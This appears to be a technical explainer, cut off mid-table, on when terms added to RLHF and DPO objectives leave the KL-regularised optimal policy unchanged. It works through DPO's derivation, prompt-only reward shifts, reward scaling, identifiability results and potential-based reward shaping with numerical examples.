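# When terms added to RLHF and direct preference objectives leave the optimal policy unchanged

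## The preference objectives and the places where a term can be added

Developers use preference training to adjust a language model towards answers that people prefer. It follows pretraining on a large body of text and, usually, supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. To create the training data, an annotator, human or machine, compares two answers to the same question and marks one as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a scoring model to these comparisons and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring model.

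Developers often add terms to each method's objective, such as a bonus for brevity, a margin for strongly preferred answers, or a signal from a teacher model. Sometimes they also state that the added term leaves the optimal policy unchanged, meaning that the best possible model under the new objective is still the best possible model under the original one. Checking this mathematical claim requires a formula for the model that the original objective selects.

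### From comparisons to a reward

A prompt x is the text a user supplies, and a response y is the whole text the model writes back. The policy π is the model's probability distribution over responses, and π(y|x) is the probability of y given x. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model before preference training, normally taken after supervised fine-tuning.

Around the time of ChatGPT's release, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), developers fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 example answers, trained a scoring model on comparisons for about 100,000 prompts, and ran reinforcement learning on about another 100,000. In 2026, preference training is one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check and distillation from several specialist models.

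The scoring model is the reward model. It assigns a number r(x,y) to each response, and what ties the number to the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how people choose:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. The labels are therefore noisy by assumption, since the worse response sometimes wins. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the response the annotator preferred and y_l is the other. This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so a prompt-only shift, which adds the same number to the reward of every response to one prompt, does not change it.

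### The KL-regularised objective and its optimum

With a reward in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation runs over prompts and over the responses that π produces. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives the usual reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near its training text, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

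The maximiser has a closed form. For one prompt, the objective is the average under π of r − β log(π/π_ref). Since r equals β log exp(r/β), that is the same as the average of

−β log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) ].

The denominator is positive but does not sum to one over responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), turns it into a probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

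The objective then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*. So π*, the target policy, is the unique maximiser, and any other policy π gives an objective value lower by β KL(π ‖ π*).

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and B's reward is higher by 1. The optimal policy gives B about 40 per cent of the time with β = 1, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time with β = 0.1. With β = 1 it still gives A more often, even though annotators prefer B in 73 per cent of comparisons, because the objective is a compromise between the reward and the reference policy.

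### The DPO loss

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first part on the right is the implicit reward, the reward that one can read off a policy by comparing it with the reference. The second part depends on the prompt alone. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model and β log Z(x) appears once for each response, with opposite signs, and cancels. What remains is a probability of winning written in terms of policies only. Replace the unknown π* by the model in training, π, and maximum likelihood yields the DPO loss:

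L_DPO = −E log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Minimising this loss recovers π* because it makes the model's preference probabilities match the true ones. For a pair of responses, let p be the true probability that the first wins and q the probability that the model's implicit rewards imply. The average loss on that pair is −p log q − (1−p) log(1−q), which is smallest at q = p. If q = p for every pair, the differences between implicit rewards equal the differences between true rewards. That fixes the implicit reward up to one constant per prompt, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one fixes the constant.

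In the toy case, training starts at a loss of log 2, about 0.693, because a model identical to its reference implies even odds for every pair. The lowest average loss a correctly specified model can reach is about 0.582, the entropy of a 73–27 label. With β = 1, the policy at that loss is exactly the RLHF optimum, which gives B about 40 per cent of the time. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two methods agree only when π* ranks the preferred response first. The toy case violates that condition, yet the methods agree, because under Bradley-Terry labels A still wins 27 per cent of the comparisons, which keeps the implicit reward gap at 1.

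*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) still uses the original algorithm's implicit reward, here to train on the results of several automatic checks, such as software tests. Two programs may each pass tests that the other fails, so that neither is strictly better.

### What the shared optimum assumes

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) states as a proposition that the policy π* is optimal for both the RLHF objective and the DPO loss. The result is idealised and depends on four assumptions.

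"Bradley-Terry labels" means that annotators prefer one response to another with probability σ of the difference in reward. "Unlimited data" means that the loss is an average over the true distribution of labels, whereas a real data set may have only one label per pair. "Full support" means that π_ref gives every response some probability and that the comparisons cover every response. "Unrestricted policy class" means that the model can represent any distribution over responses, which is the general class for which Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum. Actual training meets these conditions approximately at best, and a model or data set that falls short of them may never reach π*.

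Kim and colleagues show that without full support, when the comparisons cover only some responses, DPO has many optimal policies, including π*. Given any policy that minimises the DPO loss, one can multiply its probabilities on the covered responses by a common factor and spread the remaining probability over the uncovered responses in any way without changing the loss. The RLHF objective still has only one optimal policy, because it scores whatever responses the policy generates.

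Two methods with the same optimum can also perform differently in practice. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small early language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the known true reward. Across 22 runs, DPO obtained more reward at each level of divergence from the reference than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward. In the later comparisons that Lambert reviews, DPO did slightly worse than reinforcement learning. The methods had the same optimum in theory, but data, optimiser and training time determined how close each came to it. An added term can also affect how close a method comes, without moving the optimum.

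### The same objective, token by token

So far we have treated a response as a single choice. But a language model writes it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and some added terms act on each token separately. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. A state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. Transitions are deterministic because the next state is the old text with the new token added to the end. A special end-of-sequence token finishes the response, and no reward follows it.

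The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio in the implicit reward breaks up into a sum:

log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = Σ log[π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)],

where s_t is the state and a_t the token chosen there. The KL penalty therefore has a share for each token. The reward model's score usually does not: in the common implementation it arrives all at once, with the last token. Reinforcement learning in general also has a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, but RLHF implementations usually set it to 1, as Lambert explains, because the unit of interest is the whole response.

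DPO has the same loss in this token-level view. Let V*(s) be the highest expected total of reward minus KL penalty that any policy can achieve from state s onwards. The 2024 derivation shows that the total reward of a response equals V* at the prompt plus the sum of β log(π*/π_ref) over the response's tokens. Two responses to the same prompt share the same V* at the prompt, so it cancels when their rewards are compared, just as β log Z(x) did.

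### Where an added term can go

An auxiliary term, meaning anything that a developer adds to the original objective, has three possible places.

A term can be added to the reward. For example, a developer who finds the model long-winded can replace r(x,y) with r(x,y) + b(x,y), where b is larger for shorter responses, and keep everything else the same. The closed form holds for any reward, so the new optimum is proportional to π_ref exp((r + b)/β). In the toy case, suppose A is the shorter response and gets a bonus of 0.1. Annotators still prefer B and its true reward is unchanged, but the gap in B's favour in the modified reward shrinks from 1 to 0.9. With β = 1, the optimal share of B drops from about 40 to about 38 per cent.

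A term can be added inside the DPO comparison. If Δ is the implicit reward of y_w minus that of y_l, a margin m changes the loss from −log σ(Δ) to −log σ(Δ − m), so Δ must be larger to reach the same loss. The idea came from reward models. In Lambert's account, Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin that reflected how strongly annotators preferred the winner. If annotators rated one response 5 and the other 2, the margin could be 3. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements. DPO with an offset does the same kind of subtraction when training a policy, and REBEL takes the margin from a reward model's scores.

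Or it can stand beside the loss as a separate summand. The everyday example is a supervised fine-tuning term, which gives

L_DPO + λ · E[−log π(y_w|x)],

with λ > 0 as its weight. The added part rewards the model for making the preferred response likely in absolute terms, while the DPO part looks only at differences. The two also behave differently in training. DPO's gradient on a pair fades as the implicit rewards come to order that pair correctly by a wide gap. The supervised term has no such brake and goes on pulling at full weight.

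A developer can pursue the same goal at any of these places. One who wants brevity could reward it, require a larger margin when the shorter response wins, or fine-tune on short answers alongside DPO. The three resulting objectives are different functions of the policy, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same maximiser.

### Why developers add terms, and what they claim

Some added terms correct a known defect, as when a brevity bonus counters RLHF's length bias, its tendency to drift towards longer answers. Others use information that the basic loss ignores, such as how strongly one response was preferred over the other, which plain DPO leaves out. The supervised term addresses a more specific problem. Because the DPO loss depends on a difference, it can fall while the model makes both responses less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.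 Kim and colleagues found that a single gradient step on a whole data set lowered the probability of many preferred responses, which they attribute partly to similarity in meaning between responses in different pairs. Adding a term that raises the probability of the preferred response is an obvious remedy. Lambert cautions that the choice among DPO's many variants matters far less than the starting model and the data.

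Some terms are also added only to make learning easier. Rafailov and colleagues point out that subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward doesn't change the optimal solution of RLHF, but leaving it out can make the gradient so noisy that training becomes unstable. Leaving the optimum unchanged is an advantage for such terms, because the developer can make learning easier without changing its goal.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a learned bonus to the reward model's score, keeps the KL penalty, and presents a "policy invariance" theorem that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. According to the proof sketch, the bonuses along a response reduce to a quantity that depends only on the first and last states. But in a language model the last state is the finished response, which the policy chooses, so the theorem needs a further condition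 on the bonus's value at that state.

An added term is sometimes meant to change the optimal policy. *IncentRL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in general, adds a preference term to an external reward and deliberately lets the optimal policy change when the two conflict. According to the paper, whether this is desirable depends on whether the preferences are guidance towards the existing task or a further requirement. The brevity bonus can be a further requirement if a developer believes that the annotators overrate long answers and adds it to move the optimum, but the same change is an error if the developer only wants training to settle faster.

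In either case, the developer needs to know whether the term has changed the optimal policy. The training curve is a poor guide, because a new term changes the plotted quantity whether or not it changes the optimal policy. The exact test is to find the policy that maximises the objective with the term included and check whether it gives every response to every prompt the same probability as π*.

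## When two reward functions have the same optimal policy

A developer can add a bonus b(x,y) to the reward without changing the target policy π* if and only if the bonus depends only on the prompt x. This follows from the closed form of π*, the KL-regularised optimum. In reinforcement learning more generally, "unchanged" often means something weaker, such as that the same response still has the highest reward. A bonus can meet that weaker standard and still change π* substantially.

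Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with β = 1:

| Response | π_ref | r | π_ref · exp(r) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each of its entries by Z gives the last column. C is the least likely response under the reference policy and the most likely under the target policy.

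### Rewards that differ by a prompt-only shift

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions r and r′ equivalent if r′(x,y) − r(x,y) = f(x) for some function f of the prompt x alone. They prove that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and the same KL-regularised optimal policy.

For pairs, the lemma about preferences holds because f(x) cancels from the difference in rewards. The lemma also covers annotators who rank several responses at once. The usual model for rankings is Plackett-Luce, in which the annotator picks the top response with probability proportional to exp(r), then picks each later response in the same way from those that remain. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every exp(r) by exp(f(x)). This factor cancels from the numerator and denominator of each probability, so every ranking stays equally likely under r and r + f, and no amount of ranking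 data can distinguish the two.

For the lemma about the optimum, put r + f into the closed form:

π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) + f(x))/β) / Σ π_ref(y′|x) exp((r(x,y′) + f(x))/β).

Every term of the sum in the denominator has the same factor exp(f(x)/β), which cancels with the one in the numerator and leaves π*.

A second proof does not use the closed form. The policy affects responses but not prompts, so the average of f(x) is the same for every policy. Adding f to the reward therefore changes every policy's objective by the same amount and does not change which policy is best. This proof also works for a model that can represent only some policies, and for penalties other than the KL divergence.

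In the example, adding 5 to all three rewards multiplies each entry in the fourth column by e⁵, about 148. Z grows by the same factor, so π* is still 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. According to Rafailov and colleagues, earlier RLHF work used such a shift to make the rewards for each prompt average zero, which lowers their variance.

### Why every other addition moves the optimum

The two lemmas show that equivalent rewards share an optimum. The converse is also true when β is fixed and the policy class is unrestricted. Let π_b be the optimum for the reward r + b, and Z_b its normalising sum. Dividing one closed form by the other gives

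π_b(y|x) / π*(y|x) = exp(b(x,y)/β) · Z(x)/Z_b(x).

If the two policies are the same, the left side equals 1 for every response that π_ref can produce. Rearranging gives b(x,y) = β log(Z_b(x)/Z(x)). The right side does not contain y, so the bonus has the same value for all these responses and is a prompt-only shift. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves the same fact about the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. Adding a function to the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged if and only if that function is constant.

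The one exception is a bonus for responses that have zero probability under π_ref. It has no effect, because the target policy never produces those responses, whatever finite reward they have. This has little practical use, because a language model's output layer is a softmax, which gives every token some probability.

In this ratio, Z_b/Z is the average of exp(b/β) under π*, so a response becomes more likely when its factor exp(b/β) is above that average and less likely when it is below. If we add 1 to the reward of A alone, A's factor is e, the average is 1.308, and A's probability rises from 0.179 to 0.372. B and C keep the same rewards but lose probability in equal proportion, ending at 0.223 and 0.405. The new policy scores lower than π* on the original objective by β KL(π_b ‖ π*), or about 0.10 (0.92 versus 1.03).

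The effect of a given bonus on the policy depends heavily on β. A bonus of 0.1 multiplies a response's weight by 1.1 when β = 1, by 2.7 when β = 0.1, and by 148 when β = 0.02.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used β = 0.02 in an experiment with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and subtracted λ/100 from the reward for each token of the response, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. By the closed form, λ = 4 divides a response's weight by e², about 7.4, for every extra token. The actual training may not follow that formula closely, because group relative policy optimization (GRPO) rescales rewards within each batch of responses to a prompt. The penalised models wrote shorter answers, but they also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, while their multiple-choice accuracy held steady.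 With λ = 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused these changes. A length penalty shifts probability from long responses to short ones, which also changes the frequency of any other trait that differs between them.

The lemmas and their converse match reward classes to policies one for one. Rafailov and colleagues show that, if π_ref gives every response some probability, each class of equivalent rewards has exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), the form of DPO's implicit reward. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any member of the class gives this one. In the example log Z is 1.027, so the rewards 0, 1 and 2 become −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Starting from 5, 6 and 7 gives the same three numbers, because log Z is then 6.027. No other member has this form, because any further shift would stop the probabilities from summing to one. DPO therefore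 loses no generality by defining the reward in terms of the policy.

All this assumes an unrestricted policy class. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) points out that this assumption often fails in practice. When the policy class is restricted, some rewards that are not equivalent can have the same best attainable policy.

### Scaling the reward

Unlike adding 5 to every reward, doubling every reward changes the optimal policy, even though both keep the responses in the same order. Doubling is the same as adding b = r, a bonus of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Because this bonus depends on the response, it isn't a prompt-only shift, and the optimal probabilities move to 0.037 for A, 0.163 for B and 0.801 for C.

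The reward appears in the closed form only as r/β. As Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying the reward by c at fixed β is equivalent to dividing β by c, so the doubled rewards give the policy that the original rewards would give at β = 0.5. Multiplying both the reward and β by c multiplies the objective by c and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If a developer switches to a reward model whose scores are twice as spread out, they must double β to keep the same optimal policy.

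The factor also has to be the same for all prompts. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward is a prompt-only shift, but dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards rescales them by a different factor for every prompt. This acts like giving each prompt its own β, with a weaker penalty where the rewards were close together and a stronger one where they were far apart.

Bradley-Terry preferences do reveal the scale of the rewards. Doubling the rewards raises the share of comparisons in which C beats A from 88 to 98 per cent. But ranking accuracy, a common test of reward models, is the same at any scale, because it measures only the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Lamparth and colleagues observe that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still lead to different policies.

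### Weaker senses of "unchanged"

The three changes to the example come apart when one asks what each of them preserves:

| Rewards of A, B, C | KL-regularised optimum at β = 1 | Same ranking of all policies by expected reward? | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (original) | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | – | C |
| 5, 6, 7 (add 5 to all) | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | Yes | C |
| 0, 2, 4 (double all) | 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 | Yes | C |
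| 1, 1, 2 (add 1 to A) | 0.372, 0.223, 0.405 | No | C |

C has the highest reward in every row. Without a KL penalty, the best policy is always to give C, so none of these changes matters by the standard of "same reward maximisers". With the penalty, only the first change leaves the optimal policy the same. The difference between the two standards shrinks as β does, because the KL-regularised optimum concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. At β = 0.1, C has more than 99.9 per cent of the probability before and after A gets its bonus.

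Keeping the ranking of all policies is a stricter condition than keeping the best one. A policy that always gives B and one that tosses a coin between A and C both earn 1 on average under the original rewards, and both earn 2 under the doubled rewards. After the bonus to A, the first still earns 1 but the second earns 1.5, so they no longer tie. Skalse and colleagues argue that the full ranking matters in practice because a reinforcement learning algorithm may not reach the best policy, and then the order of the others decides which result is preferable.

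For a single choice among responses, two rewards give the same ranking of policies by expected reward exactly when r′ = c·r + f(x), where c is positive and the same for every prompt. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version for multi-step tasks. They also prove that rewards with the same best actions can always differ in how they rank policies, except in a task with one state and two actions. This example therefore needs a third response, because with only two, any change that keeps the better one ahead preserves the whole ranking of policies.

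These rankings use expected reward alone. Under the KL-regularised objective, doubling the rewards can change the ranking. With the original rewards, the reference policy scores 0.70 and "always C" scores 2 − log 5, about 0.39, because it incurs a large penalty for departing from the reference. Doubling the rewards reverses the order, with scores of 1.40 and 2.39. At a fixed β, two rewards with the same regularised optimum can differ only by a shift that depends only on the prompt. This shift adds the same amount to every policy's score, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order under the regularised objective.

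A change to the reward can also shrink the set of optimal policies without adding new ones. Suppose B's reward were 2, the same as C's. Without a KL penalty, every mixture of B and C would be optimal. An extra 0.1 for B breaks the tie and leaves "always B" as the only optimum, which is still optimal under the original reward. Bonuses like this can't make an inferior response optimal as long as the largest exceeds the smallest by less than the gap between the best reward and the next best. Under the KL-regularised objective, the optimum is always a single policy, so there is no tie to break, and the extra 0.1 moves B's share from 0.528 to 0.553.

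Two optimal policies can also be equal only in the limit. If A's bonus is λ instead of 1, its probability is 0.194 at λ = 0.1 and 0.180 at λ = 0.01, compared with 0.179 in π*. The difference shrinks roughly in proportion to λ and disappears only at λ = 0. A proof that the optimum is recovered "as the coefficient goes to zero" therefore concerns a sequence of objectives. It applies to a training run that phases the term out, but a run that keeps a small fixed coefficient has a slightly different optimal policy.

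Whether a bonus preserves the optimal policy also depends on the reward it is added to. Adding 1 to A is safe when A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If a retrained reward model gave A a score of 1.5, the same bonus would raise A to 2.5, above C. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) examines which bonuses preserve the set of optimal policies whatever the original reward is. If the original reward is zero everywhere, all policies are optimal. They must all remain optimal when the bonus is the only reward, so the bonus must give every policy the same expected total. Such a bonus adds the same constant to every policy's expected total under any other reward too, so it preserves the full ranking. For a single choice among responses, only a bonus that depends solely on the prompt does this. A developer who wants a guarantee that holds when the reward model changes must therefore meet this strict condition,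 even if the aim is only to keep the same best response.

### What data and policies reveal about the reward

Skalse and colleagues study the same equivalences in reward learning, the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour or judgements. For each kind of evidence, they ask which changes to the reward would leave the evidence unchanged, even with infinite data. They also ask which changes would leave each kind of policy computed from the reward unchanged. Evidence is sufficient for computing a policy if every change to the reward that preserves the evidence also preserves the policy.

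Their setting is a general decision process with many steps, in which a trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions. For a language model, a trajectory would be a prompt and its response. The table leaves out changes to rewards that the agent can never collect. Potential-based shaping, in the middle column, adds to each step's reward a difference between numbers assigned to successive states. The right-hand column shows what the results imply for one prompt and a single choice of response.

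| Evidence or policy | Changes to the reward that leave it the same | For one prompt and one choice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total reward of each trajectory | Potential-based shaping with potential zero at the start | None |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories, Bradley-Terry style | Potential-based shaping with one common starting potential | Adding a constant |
| Choices between lotteries over trajectories | The same shaping, and positive scaling | Positive scaling and adding a constant |
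| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories | At least the same shaping and positive scaling | Any change that keeps the order |
| Entropy-regularised optimal policy | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible next states at the same average | Adding a constant |
| Set of all reward-maximising policies | Any change that keeps the same best actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same responses on top |

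The entropy-regularised policy is closest to the RLHF policy. It maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and RLHF's KL penalty is equivalent to that bonus plus an extra reward of β log π_ref. This extra reward does not depend on r, so the result also applies to RLHF. Moving reward between possible next states is irrelevant to text, because each token leads to exactly one next state.

DPO depends on a match between two rows of the table. Adding a constant to the reward changes neither the noisy comparisons nor the regularised optimum. In their general result, Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between trajectories with different starting points, so the constant must be the same for every starting point. But RLHF annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts.

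Noiseless comparisons reveal less about the rewards than noisy ones. An annotator who never errs always prefers C to B, whether the gap is 1 or 9. An annotator who errs in Bradley-Terry fashion picks B 27 per cent of the time when the gap is 1 and almost never when it is 9, so the error rate measures the gap. The size of the gap affects the optimal policy. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 put the responses in the same order as the original 0, 1 and 2, but at β = 1 they give C 99.97 per cent of the probability instead of 53. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, which would include many labels for each pair. One label per pair is too few to measure any pair's error rate, so a model can estimate the gap only by generalising across similar pairs.

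If the assumed amount of noise is wrong, the fitted reward has the wrong scale. Suppose annotators are more consistent than expected and prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(2(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))). A Bradley-Terry fit then recovers 2r, and at β = 1 the developer gets the policy for doubled rewards, with C at 0.801. Skalse and Abate analyse a related case, in which a learner infers the reward from an agent whose choices are noisy in the same exponential way. There, misjudging the amount of noise is the only error in the model of behaviour that preserves the ranking of policies by expected reward. The correct ranking is enough for maximising the reward, but in RLHF the scale also determines how far the policy moves from the reference.

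Skalse and Abate later proved which changes preserve the full ranking of policies, a question the 2023 paper left open. Rewards with the same entropy-regularised policy always rank policies alike by expected reward, and rewards that rank policies alike always have the same optimal policies. Neither converse holds, because doubling the rewards keeps the ranking but changes the entropy-regularised policy, and the bonus to A keeps the optimal policies but changes the ranking. Other sources of information about the reward can't always be ordered this way. For example, some shaping changes the long-run values of individual actions but not the exact trajectory totals, while other changes affect the totals but not those values. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always narrows down the reward further than either does alone.

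## Potential-based shaping and its conditions

When a response is a single choice, an added term leaves the target policy unchanged only if it depends on the prompt alone. When an agent acts in several steps, the bonus can differ from step to step, provided that its total is the same whatever the agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general recipe for such bonuses, now known as potential-based shaping.

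### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reward shaping means adding training rewards to guide a learner whose real reward comes rarely or late. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used it to train a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. In a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Each lap earned reward on the stretch towards the goal and incurred no penalty on the way back.

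Klassen's slides include a small version of the problem. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move between positions has a reward of -1, and entering the goal has a reward of 100, so going straight there from the first position gives a total of 97. If we add 3 to the reward for every forward move between positions, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives -1, so going forward and back again adds 1 to the total. Without discounting, the agent can always increase its total by making one more round trip before it enters the goal.

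The fix is to subtract the same reward for moving back that the bonus adds for moving forward. Suppose the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal also has a potential of 9, and the bonus for each move is the change in potential. A round trip between neighbouring positions then has a total reward of −2, as it did without the bonus. The total reward for the direct ride rises by 9, from 97 to 106. Every other route from the first position to the goal also gains exactly 9, because its potential also rises from 0 to 9.

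### The theorem and two proofs

The general setting is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state s′ given the current state s and action a, a reward R(s,a,s′), and a discount factor γ. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state. Potential-based shaping adds

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. The theorem states that the process with reward R + F has the same optimal policies as the process with reward R.

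The first proof adds up the bonuses along a trajectory. Over three steps, with discounting, they are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum over T steps telescopes to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the process never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded, then γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. Shaping then subtracts the same constant, Φ(s₀), from the return of every trajectory that starts in s₀, so it does not change which policy is best.

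The second proof works state by state. Let Q(s,a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)],

where the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))].

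This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The shaped values are therefore Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Shaping changes the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

Klassen points out that the same identity holds for the values of any fixed policy, not only the optimal one. A policy whose value is 2 below the optimum under the original reward is also 2 below the optimum under the shaped reward. Potential-based shaping therefore also preserves near-optimal policies, and the argument also holds if the agent can represent only some policies.

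### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which readers easily overstate. They write in their abstract that any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the process. The one exception they allow is multiplying the reward by a positive constant. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged when there is no KL penalty but, as the previous section showed, can change it when there is one.

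Suppose an agent can get from a start to a goal through either of two rooms, M and N, with no discounting. A bonus adds 1 to the reward for entering M and nothing anywhere else. No potential Φ can produce this bonus, because a potential would add the same total, Φ(goal) − Φ(start), to both routes, while the bonus adds 1 to the route through M and 0 to the route through N. If the original reward for the route through M is 3, the bonus raises it to 4. This changes the optimal route if the route through N has a reward of 3.5, but not if it has a reward of 5.

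The construction works for any bonus that is not a difference of potentials, at least when γ is 1 and each action has a certain outcome. If all routes between any two states gave the same total bonus, one could define Φ(s) as the total collected from some fixed state to s, and the bonus would be potential-based. So two routes with the same endpoints must give different totals. One can then design an environment where the agent chooses between them and the original reward slightly favours the one with the smaller bonus.

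The converse therefore guarantees only that each bonus of another form changes the optimum in some environment, which may not be the one a developer cares about. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, corrects the common reading that all useful shaping signals must be potential-based. A developer who knows nothing about the environment needs a potential-based bonus, but some knowledge of it may justify another kind.

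### The same result with a KL penalty

The 1999 theorem concerns policies that maximise reward alone, but potential-based shaping also leaves the probabilities of a KL-regularised optimum exactly as they were.

With a penalty of β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) at each step, the optimal policy satisfies three equations:

Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β).

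The last two equations are the closed form for a single choice, applied in every state, with Q in place of the reward and V, the "soft" value of the state, in place of β log Z.

Now add F to the reward and try Q − Φ and V − Φ as the new values. The first equation holds, because

E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′))] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

The second holds because subtracting Φ(s) from every Q in a state takes a common factor exp(−Φ(s)/β) out of the sum, and β times the logarithm of that factor is −Φ(s). When γ is below 1 the equations have only one bounded solution, so these are the shaped values. For finite episodes one can solve the equations backwards from the last step and reach the same conclusion, given the condition on terminal states below. In the third equation the two shifts cancel:

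π′(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − Φ(s) − V(s) + Φ(s))/β) = π(a|s).

Suppose, for example, that the reference policy gives two actions equal probability, their Q-values are 1 and 2, and β = 1. The optimal policy then chooses the second action 73 per cent of the time. If the state's potential is 3, the Q-values become −2 and −1, but the percentage stays the same. The proof also covers an entropy bonus, which is the special case of a uniform reference policy.

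The same result follows more quickly from the telescoping sum. Shaping adds the same constant to every policy's expected reward, so the earlier argument for prompt-only shifts also applies.

### Where the episode ends

Most training runs consist of episodes that stop. The total bonus for an episode of T steps is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

and the first part no longer vanishes. The agent has no influence over s₀, but its actions do affect where the episode ends and, when γ is below 1, how much the final potential counts.

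*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits from a state with potential 0. The columns on the right show each exit's value to the agent at γ = 1.

| Exit | Reward | Potential | Reward plus shaping | The same, with terminal potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
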